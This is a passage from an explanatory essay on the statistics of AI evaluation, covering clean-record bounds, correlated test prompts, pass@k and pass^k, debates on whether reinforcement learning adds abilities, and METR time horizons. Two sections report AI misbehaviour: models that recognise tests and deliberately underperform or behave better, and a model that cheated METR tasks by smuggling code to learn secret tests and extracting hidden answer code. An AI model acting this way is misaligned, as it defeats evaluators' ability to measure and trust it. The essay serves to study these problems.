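Below the crossing, harm is so rare that a clean record is likely under both hypotheses, so it is almost no evidence for either. A single harm is unlikely under both, but twice as likely under the riskier one. Above the crossing, a clean record becomes less and less likely under the riskier hypothesis, so it becomes good evidence for the safer one.

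In the top two rows, even a harmful output favours the safer hypothesis, which may seem odd. At a harm rate of 1 per cent, the riskier hypothesis predicts about five harms in 520 prompts, and the safer one predicts between two and three. A single harm is fewer than either predicts, but closer to the safer prediction. In a test of this size, one harm counts in the model's favour when the riskier hypothesis puts the harm rate above about 0.27 per cent.

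Kaur points out this change of direction but still presents the clean record at 1 per cent as 1.4 times as strong as one harm, which the abstract describes as "outweighing a single reproduced failure". Both results shift the odds the same way at that rate, so the wording wrongly suggests that they conflict. The clean record conflicts with the harm and is the stronger evidence only between about 0.13 and 0.27 per cent, where neither shifts the odds by more than 2 to 1. The part of the result about rare harms is more useful.

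The numbers also depend on the choice of hypotheses. One harm can count for at most 2 to 1 here, because the harm rates differ by a factor of two. If the safer model produced harm a hundredth as often as the riskier one, a single harm could count for nearly 100 to 1, and the crossing for 520 prompts would move up to about 0.45 per cent. Under both hypotheses, the model can produce the harm. One reproduced harmful output would refute the claim that it cannot, which no clean record can prove.

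Kaur's sample sizes follow from the same formula. To favour the safer hypothesis by 10 to 1, a tester needs 458 clean prompts if the riskier rate is 1 per cent, 4,602 if it is 0.1 per cent, and 460,514 if it is 0.001 per cent. The figure of 458 is higher than the 299 in the rule-of-three table because distinguishing a rate of 1 per cent from a rate of 0.5 per cent is harder than showing that the rate is below 1 per cent. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Kaur concludes that existing test sets are large enough for common harms, but that for very rare harms developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of continuing to enlarge the test sets.

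Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company, and the company may well have an interest in how people value such tests. The work is a preprint from July 2026, but the derivation is short enough for anyone to check. Its weak point is that, like the rule of three, it assumes the prompts are independent trials.

### Ten wordings of one question

Suppose the ten successes in the first example were all answers to one question in ten wordings, and the model had memorised the answer. Together they would count as about one success, favouring the higher rate by 1.6 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. The failure, on a different question, would still favour the lower rate by 8 to 1. The full record would then favour the lower rate by about 5 to 1, instead of the higher rate by 12 to 1.

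Real test sets are rarely that bad, but their authors often write many prompts from a few templates. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of items by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A test of 520 prompts then carries about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit after a clean record rises from 0.6 per cent to about 2. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean record easier to get by luck.

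Kaur's example of the problem is the model card that Anthropic published for Claude 2 in 2023. It reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, or 1.2 per cent. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and in one of the four cases only about half of the responses were harmful. The card doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate how often a response was harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

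Independence fails most completely when a human expert attacks the model and chooses each message in the light of the last reply. Kaur counts a hundred such messages as one trial. (Whether failures found by that kind of search should count in the same way is a separate matter.)

### The wrong inputs and the wrong marks

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for inputs like those in the test. A model might read printed invoices perfectly but misread one handwritten invoice in five. It could pass a test of 3,000 printed invoices and still misread 10 per cent of the invoices in an office where half are handwritten. Testing it on more printed invoices would make the tester more certain of its failure rate on printed invoices, but wouldn't reveal the problem with handwritten ones.

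Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 messages that real users had sent to chatbots. Prompts within the test sets resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' messages. That is unsurprising, since most users aren't asking for anything harmful, and the test sets might still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Without one, nobody can say whether a failure rate on AdvBench overstates or understates how often attackers would succeed.

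Grading errors can distort the result in either direction. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harms when they report none. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) gives an example from tests of bias, where the harm can be that a model refuses one group's requests more often than another's. A standard classifier of toxic language flagged none of the refusals. A language model acting as judge flagged refusal as a harm about one time in fifteen, and it couldn't compare refusal rates between groups because it was given only one response at a time. If a grader catches one failure in fifteen, 299 clean marks put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 15 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for a grader that catches every failure.

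Graders also mark some correct answers wrong, as Apple's did with the river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. If a grader wrongly fails 1 per cent of correct answers, a perfect model has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 299 attempts. Evaluators should therefore check the marking before declaring a universal claim false.

Researchers don't always run the checks that would catch such problems. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which studies how models respond to harmful requests in encoded form, reports one such omission. The researchers had called one check on the responses a requirement for valid results, but later found that they had never applied it to one of their main tables. When they did, it rejected four of the nine results.

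### Models that behave differently when tested

Larger samples don't help if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Kaur cites experiments by Teun van der Weij and colleagues showing that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations.

Suppose a tester puts the odds at 9 to 1 that a model is safe rather than an unsafe one that behaves well whenever it detects a test. If the unsafe model would always detect this test, a clean record is certain under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is then 1 whether the tester runs ten prompts or a million, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. The trials are not independent in the way the formulas require, because a single fact, whether the model has recognised the test, decides all of them.

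Kaur recommends that testers first run their procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, to see how often the test brings it out. This is a sensible check on the prompts and the grader. But if the model under test hides its ability and the reference model doesn't, the check will make the test look more sensitive than it is. To tell a safe model from one that hides its ability, the tester needs evidence that would differ between the two, such as how the model behaves when it sees no sign of a test.

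## What does one success in many attempts show?

A safety tester may treat one harmful output in several hundred attempts as a warning. Developers often present the same kind of result as an achievement when the task is useful, saying, for example, that a model can write a program because one of its hundred attempts worked. Whether that is fair depends on what happens to the other 99 attempts and on how likely a system without the ability would be to succeed at least once by luck.

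### Two scores for repeated attempts

A programmer can throw away programs that don't work, so researchers who test code-writing models often ask whether any of several attempts succeeded. The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) credits the score to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and gives a reliable way to estimate it. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python, on 164 short programming problems. Each problem came with unit tests, which run the program on a few inputs and check its results.

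A shop that uses a model to answer customers needs it to be reliable, because every customer expects a correct answer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. Their benchmark tests models as customer-service agents for a shop and an airline, with another language model playing the customer.

If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, then for that task

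pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

pass^k = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. With one attempt, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate. With more attempts, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless the model always or never succeeds.

Two imaginary models both average 50 per cent. Model A succeeds half the time on every task, while model B always solves one half of the tasks and never solves the other. (*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pair.) After eight attempts at each task, their scores are very different.

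| Model | One attempt | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 per cent | 99.6 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| B | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |

As in the earlier multiplication example, A suits someone who can recognise a correct answer, while B suits someone who needs every answer to be correct and gives B only tasks it can do.

A tester doesn't know *p*, and has to estimate the scores from *n* attempts at a task, of which *c* succeeded. The method is to imagine drawing *k* of the *n* attempts at random. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the chance that all *k* are failures is C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), so the estimates are

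pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

With five successes in ten attempts and *k* = 3, both fractions are 10/120, which gives a pass@3 of 92 per cent and a pass^3 of 8 per cent. Putting *c*/*n* = 0.5 into the simpler formulas would give 87.5 and 12.5 per cent. Averaged over many repetitions of a test, the simpler formulas underestimate pass@k and overestimate pass^k, while the estimates from random draws are correct. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for *k* up to 100.

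Comparing the scores can also show whether a real model is more like A or B. In the shop, GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of tasks in a single attempt and about 25 per cent in all eight attempts. With a 61 per cent chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2 per cent, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The choice between these scores is central to a dispute about how reasoning models get their abilities. Developers train these models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They start with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and have it attempt problems many times. A program checks each final answer, and the developers adjust the model's weights to make the successful attempts more probable.

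Training of this kind clearly raises the success rate of a single attempt. But it might do so by making the model produce more often what it could already produce occasionally. In that case, the base model, given enough attempts, should solve everything the trained model solves.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning. Both versions of each model got the same prompts, without solved examples, on six mathematics benchmarks.

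The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models improved faster with more attempts and overtook them on every benchmark within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, one trained model began nearly 30 points ahead but eventually fell behind. A base model could also solve almost all the AIME problems that its trained version could solve.

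In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues tracked a model during training. Its single-attempt success rate rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent on the training problems, while its pass@256 steadily declined. Training had made the model more dependable on some problems and nearly eliminated its chance of solving others. Less varied answers explain only part of the decline. When the researchers raised a trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, it improved slightly but still did worse than the base model.

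Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning methods do not give a model new ways to reason. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, did better. A model distilled from DeepSeek R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

A high pass@k can be misleading when the answer is easy to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and note that with astronomically many attempts even random tokens would contain a correct solution, as with UNIFORM. They give two responses. First, their results were similar for programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the unit tests. Second, they read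 the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved, those with a success rate below 5 per cent. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 of these, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME problems, the figures were five of six and four of six, after they left out one unclear case for the base model.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion by checking much more of the reasoning. They count an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the steps leading to it are correct. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they had a small DeepSeek model mark each one several times and checked some of its most difficult decisions themselves.

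Their 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k, as in Yue and colleagues' results. But the trained model kept a clear lead under the stricter score on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are the better test because they appeared after the base model's training data ended.

A judge that sometimes accepts bad reasoning would probably help the base model more, since the base model gets more answers right by luck. That kind of error would tend to understate the trained model's lead. Rejecting sound but untidy solutions would be a more serious problem if the base model writes more of them, because it would exaggerate the lead.

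Lucky answers can't explain everything Yue and colleagues found. Wen and colleagues saw little difference between the base and trained models on two easier benchmarks. On Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had reported that the base model led by 9 points, they saw no improvement from training. They suggest that training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers didn't prepare the model for Minerva's physics questions and less restricted answer formats. That seems plausible, but it means the benefit of the training was narrow.

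### Requiring a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues still judge success by the final answer, but measure how often the model gets it right. Their score, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which the model succeeds in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. In the example above, model A scores 100 per cent up to τ = 0.5 and zero beyond it, while model B scores 50 per cent at every threshold above zero.

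In one set of probability questions, the answers take only 30 different values. A program that picks one of the 30 at random is right only one time in 30, but it has a 97 per cent chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. It would get nearly full marks on pass@100, which counts a question as solved if any of 100 attempts is right, and nothing on Cover@0.2, which requires at least 20 per cent of attempts to be right.

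The two scores are closely related. pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and the weight at each threshold is

*k*(1 − τ)<sup>*k* − 1</sup>.

For *k* = 1, every threshold has the same weight, and the result is the ordinary success rate. For *k* = 256, half of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.27 per cent. A pass@256 score therefore mostly measures how many problems the model solves at least once in a few hundred attempts, and depends very little on how many it solves dependably.

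Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several methods and tested it on five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from its training problems. The table shows the starting model and two trained versions, one trained with GRPO, a common method, and the other with KL-Cov, a method meant to keep the model exploring.

| Model | Average success rate | Solved in at least 20 per cent of attempts | Solved in at least 80 per cent of attempts |
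|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.3 per cent | 14.9 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| GRPO | 17.9 per cent | 22.7 per cent | 12.0 per cent |
| KL-Cov | 28.3 per cent | 33.6 per cent | 23.3 per cent |

On the unfamiliar probability questions, the starting model did best when the threshold was below 1 per cent, but its score was much lower at 2.5 per cent. On a set of integration problems, one of the five trained models did worse than the starting model by every measure.

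These results are a good reason not to tell people, at least those who need to rely on the starting model, that it "can do" the problems it solves once in several hundred attempts. But they don't settle whether training added an ability. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from 1 to 80 per cent, Yue and colleagues could say that training strengthened something already there, and the minimum success rate gives no reason to disagree.

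### Problems the base model never solved

To show that reinforcement learning adds abilities, researchers need problems that the base model doesn't solve even in many attempts. These problems are also the hardest to train on, because when every attempt fails, all attempts get the same reward and the common training methods have nothing to reinforce.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report in *ProRL* that much longer training led models to strategies that the base models never found, even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a way to get training started on a family of programming problems that the base model never solved. At first, the model got partial credit for each test its program passed. This raised its rate of complete success to a level still less than 1 per cent, but that was enough to switch to rewarding only complete success. For about 450 more training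 steps, almost nothing changed. Then the model suddenly found the key strategy and went on to solve nearly all the problems.

*From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))* reports that a model can learn to combine skills it already has. The models first learned individual functions, such as *f* and *g*, and then learned through reinforcement learning to compute *f*(*g*(*x*)), a combination they had not seen. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that this kind of learning depended on the earlier training. When that training included some two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without two-part problems in the earlier training, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately.

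*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation that fits both results. Knowing the parts is enough only if the model sometimes combines them correctly during training, because otherwise there is no success to reward. In experiments with three small models, some that had mastered every part didn't improve at all with reinforcement learning. After training on a modest number of worked examples of the combination, they succeeded occasionally, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. Qu argues that researchers must measure what the base model can do before they can say whether reinforcement learning creates abilities. A model that already finds complete solutions only needs to find them more often. One that knows only the parts must learn to combine them, and one that lacks some of the parts probably needs other training first.

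Improving old skills can also let a model solve problems it almost never solved before. Errors compound over a long solution, as they did in the 20-token answer. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time finds the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. At 95 per cent accuracy per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* explains the apparent new abilities of trained models in this way. On this account, the model has learned no new kind of step, yet it can do something it practically couldn't do before. People who accept this explanation might still disagree about whether to call the result a new ability.

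### Evidence from 2026

Several experiments from 2026 support Yue and colleagues when training is short and the problems are within the base model's reach. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong at temperature zero before training but right afterwards. With 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. But it was right in 23.5 per cent of single attempts, so these problems were not far beyond it. The paper also found that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

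*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that setting only the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring its performance close to that of the trained version. Two tokens can't contain the solution to a problem, so in those cases the base model must already have had most of the ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internals and found that training had changed which outputs they tended to produce, but not how they represented errors in arithmetic.

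By contrast, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models partway through learning from text, and improved both pass@1 and pass@32. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier work, because the base models there sometimes needed more than a hundred attempts to overtake the models trained with reinforcement learning.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) challenges the use of pass@256 as evidence. It followed individual problems through training and found that some unsolved ones became solvable, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. The overall score can therefore fall even though the model has become able to solve some new problems. The objection is good, but luck may account for some of the changes. A model with a constant 0.3 per cent success rate on a problem will fail all 256 attempts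 about 46 per cent of the time, so the problem can seem to become solvable when the next 256 attempts include a success.

Yue and colleagues' finding has held up for common training methods on ordinary benchmarks, but not as a limit on what reinforcement learning can do. In the experiments that clearly went beyond the base model, something besides the reward for a correct answer usually helped, such as partial credit or a few worked examples. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that new abilities should be credited to the whole process, including any search or new information, and not to reinforcement learning alone. Most of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and it may not apply to the leading systems of 2026.

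### When one success is enough

One success is enough when someone can easily recognise it and keep the result. A program that passes thorough tests will keep working no matter how many failed versions came before it. A mathematical proof likewise stays valid after any number of failed attempts, and if a model writes it in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the model.

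A hundred random guesses at a question with 30 possible answers will probably include a right one, but random guessing would almost never produce a long proof that passes a checker. Even after thousands of failures, one such proof is therefore strong evidence that the system can find proofs of some kind. The system could still have copied the proof from its training text or had help from people, and a single proof doesn't show how many other theorems it could prove.

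The failed attempts do affect the cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, one success takes 1/*p* independent attempts on average, so its expected cost is the cost of one attempt, including the check, divided by *p*. In one example from Chen and colleagues, 0.5 per cent of Codex's attempts produced a correct function to undo a code that rotates letters in groups of three. If an attempt and its check cost 10 cents, a working program would cost about $20 on average. In another of their examples, the success rate was 17 per cent, so the cost would be about 60 cents. Anyone who announces a verified result should therefore report the number of attempts and their cost, including attempts on problems that the model never solved. Readers need these figures to estimate what the next result will cost.

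The checker must also be much more accurate than the model. Suppose 0.5 per cent of a model's programs are correct, and the tests accept all of those and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Two thirds of the accepted programs will then be wrong. Chen and colleagues used fewer than eight tests per problem on average, which may not be enough to catch every mistake. A proof checker is far stricter, but it checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to check that the statement means what the mathematician intended.

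Training can make a model less useful to someone who has a good way to check its answers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts help most on problems that a model solves only occasionally. If training raises the average success rate but eliminates those occasional successes, the model becomes better for a user who takes the first answer and worse for one who searches through hundreds, so whether it has improved depends on how it is used.

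### When nobody can check the answer

Without a checker, one of the attempts may be correct, but nobody knows which. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters using Codex-S, an improved version of Codex.

| How one program is chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| A single attempt | 37.7 per cent |
| The one of 100 attempts with the highest average log-probability per token | 44.5 per cent |
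| One of 100 attempts that passes the unit tests | 77.5 per cent |

Choosing programs by the model's own probabilities achieved only about a sixth of the improvement that choosing by tests did. The result for choosing by tests is itself a best case, because the same tests were used to select and score the programs. A programmer who wants a new function usually doesn't yet have a complete set of tests for it.

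Taking a vote among the attempts, as Meyerson and colleagues did, doesn't always solve the problem either. If a model finds the correct answer in 5 per cent of attempts and makes the same mistake in 40 per cent, voting will almost always select the mistake.

Some tasks allow only one attempt. In the shop that Yao and colleagues simulate, an agent can cancel or change a pending order only once. If it changes the wrong item, it doesn't help the customer that the agent would have got it right on another attempt. For a task like this, pass^k is the relevant score, and pass@8 would make the agent look much better than it is. Someone attacking a computer network, by contrast, may be able to try again after each failure and needs to get in only once.

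### A bet on five pictures

A bet about image generators shows how much can depend on the number of attempts. In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was arguing with a commenter called Vitor about whether these programs would soon be able to put the right objects in the right relations to one another. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* gives the terms of their bet. In June 2025, they would give the best available generator five prompts. One asked for a stained glass picture of a woman in a library, with a raven perched on her shoulder and carrying a key. According to Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, the generator would produce ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was completely correct.

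So the bet was about pass@10. A generator that drew each scene correctly only once in 15 attempts would have an even chance of getting any one prompt right within ten images, which would give Alexander an even chance of winning.

Even this was too hard for the generators of 2022. Alexander claimed victory that September after getting some good pictures from Google's Imagen. But his readers objected, and Surge AI's professional labellers examined the images and found that he hadn't won. In July 2025 he announced in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that the judge, the writer Gwern, had agreed that he had now won.

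In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, accepts that Alexander won but denies that the generators have mastered this kind of task. He argues that success on some prompts doesn't show mastery of everything they were meant to represent. The five prompts had also been public for three years, so the developers could have trained on them or on pictures made to match them. Ullman kept most of his variations private to prevent this.

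Marcus then asked GPT-4o, the model Alexander had used, for a picture of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. A generator that drew this scene correctly 95 per cent of the time would fail four times in a row only about six times in a million, so the failures are strong evidence against mastery of that prompt. They don't show that GPT-4o would have failed under the rules of the bet, which allowed ten images. If it drew the scene correctly in one of every 15 attempts on average, it would fail the first four about three quarters of the time.

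Alexander and Marcus could therefore both be right about the pictures. The bet showed that success was possible on at least three prompts, but mastery would require reliable success on new ones. Marcus offered another bet that it would still be easy at the end of 2027 to find prompts on which such systems fail. To settle it, they would need to agree on who chooses the prompts and how many images the system may produce for each.

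## How is reliability measured?

Most tests fix the tasks and measure how often a model succeeds. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead fixes a success rate, usually 50 per cent, and works out how long a task can get before the model drops below that rate. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) calls the resulting chart the most famous in AI.

### Timing tasks on people

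*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work by itself. A model is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

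METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to finish as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The model gets tools and attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

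P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>),

where P is the chance of success, t the length of the task in human time, h the 50 per cent horizon and β the steepness. This is the same kind of curve that Zhou and colleagues fitted to levels of difficulty, with the logarithm of human time as the level. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which the chance is 80 per cent.

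A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A few attempts at a particular two-hour task would therefore often show whether GPT-5 can do it.

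The human times come from testers whom METR compares to new employees or freelancers, because they start without any knowledge of the project. A person who already knew the code would usually finish sooner, so a two-hour task in METR's collection may take much less than two hours for the person who would otherwise do it.

Tasks that take people longer are not always harder for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Moving a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

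### Half the time or four times in five

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. Its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes, so someone who needs it to succeed four times in five would have to stick to tasks less than a tenth as long.

A curve through those two points has a steepness of about 0.58. Extending it to shorter tasks gives a 90 per cent horizon of about 7 minutes and a 99 per cent horizon of about 7 seconds. The 99 per cent figure is unreliable because the curve may have the wrong shape so far from most of the data.

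In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus praised the care METR had taken over its tasks but called the premise of the graph flawed. He found it strange to rate a problem by how long experts take to solve it, and then to rate a model by the length of problem it gets right half the time. He was also responding to people who concluded from the graph that AI would soon do "a reasonable job" on most long and messy tasks, a description few employers would give to the work of someone who failed half the time.

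METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. METR also says the result would depend much more on choices about method and on broken tasks. If a bug makes one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect model will get only 99 per cent right. Small errors in the success rate also matter more. On the curve for Opus 4.5, mistaking 49 per cent for 50 would put the 50 per cent horizon off by about 7 per cent, while mistaking 98 per cent for 99 would put the 99 per cent horizon off by a factor of more than three.

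These are good reasons to compare models at 50 per cent, but they don't show what a model can be trusted to do. METR adds that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates, and that it expects the same at higher reliability. Even at similar growth rates, the delay between the two can be long. If both horizons double every four months and the 80 per cent horizon stays at about a tenth of the 50 per cent horizon, the 80 per cent horizon will take about 14 months to reach the present 50 per cent horizon.

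### Running out of long tasks

To find where a model's success rate crosses 50 per cent, METR needs some tasks that the model solves and others that it fails. By 2026 it was running short of tasks that models failed. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new results fell within the earlier margins of error. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest tasks in the new set.

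METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours. After METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, the estimate in March 2026 was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because there are few of the longest tasks and the human times for them are more often guesses. Her colleague David Rein, quoted by Lee, also calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

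In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The news site The Decoder reports the result as at least 16 hours and notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Each of those five tasks is therefore a fifth of the evidence at that length. We can safely conclude that Mythos Preview does better on these tasks than the models of 2025, but we can't tell by how much.

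Later in the year, METR extended its tests with new evaluations of work that matters to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to an MIT Technology Review account summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. Longer programming tasks can extend the chart's range, but a horizon measured on them wouldn't reveal weaknesses like these.

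### When a model cheats

In June 2026 METR calculated three very different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same attempts, changing only how it treated cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

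| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The disagreement is entirely about what counts as success. The model's horizon was more than 270 hours if success means getting the marking program to accept the answer, but 11.3 hours if it means doing the task as instructed. Someone who pays for working software needs the second definition, because a program that passes its tests without working is useless to them.

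The usual rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, can still underestimate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly without the shortcut. Leaving those attempts out instead assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. It also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so the figure of 71 hours is nearly useless.

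METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. It also thinks the wording of the prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the background conditions matter here too. It judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend.

### A constant risk of failure

If METR can't measure a 99 per cent horizon directly, perhaps someone could calculate it from the 50 per cent one. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model that would make this possible. He supposed that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each successive minute of a task, measured in human time, however far it has got. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

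P = 2<sup>−t/h</sup>,

where h is again the 50 per cent horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Half of the attempts survive to length h, a quarter to 2h and an eighth to 3h. Statisticians call the risk of failing at each moment the hazard, so this is a constant-hazard model. It is the arithmetic of compounding errors from the Tower of Hanoi, with minutes in place of moves.

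To find the 80 per cent horizon, we set P to 0.8 and solve for t:

t = h × log<sub>2</sub>(1 / 0.8) ≈ 0.32h.

Similarly, the 90 per cent horizon is 0.15h and the 99 per cent horizon is about h/69. With the model, a single measurement is enough to calculate the horizon at any reliability.

For Opus 4.5, Ord's formula predicts an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes, which is 0.32 of the 50 per cent horizon. METR's figure was 27 minutes, or 0.09 of the 50 per cent horizon. The table compares the chances of success from Ord's formula with those from a METR-style curve through the two published horizons.

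| Length of task | Constant hazard | Curve through METR's two figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.8 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 27 minutes | 94 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 2 hours | 75 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 16 hours | 10 per cent | 33 per cent |

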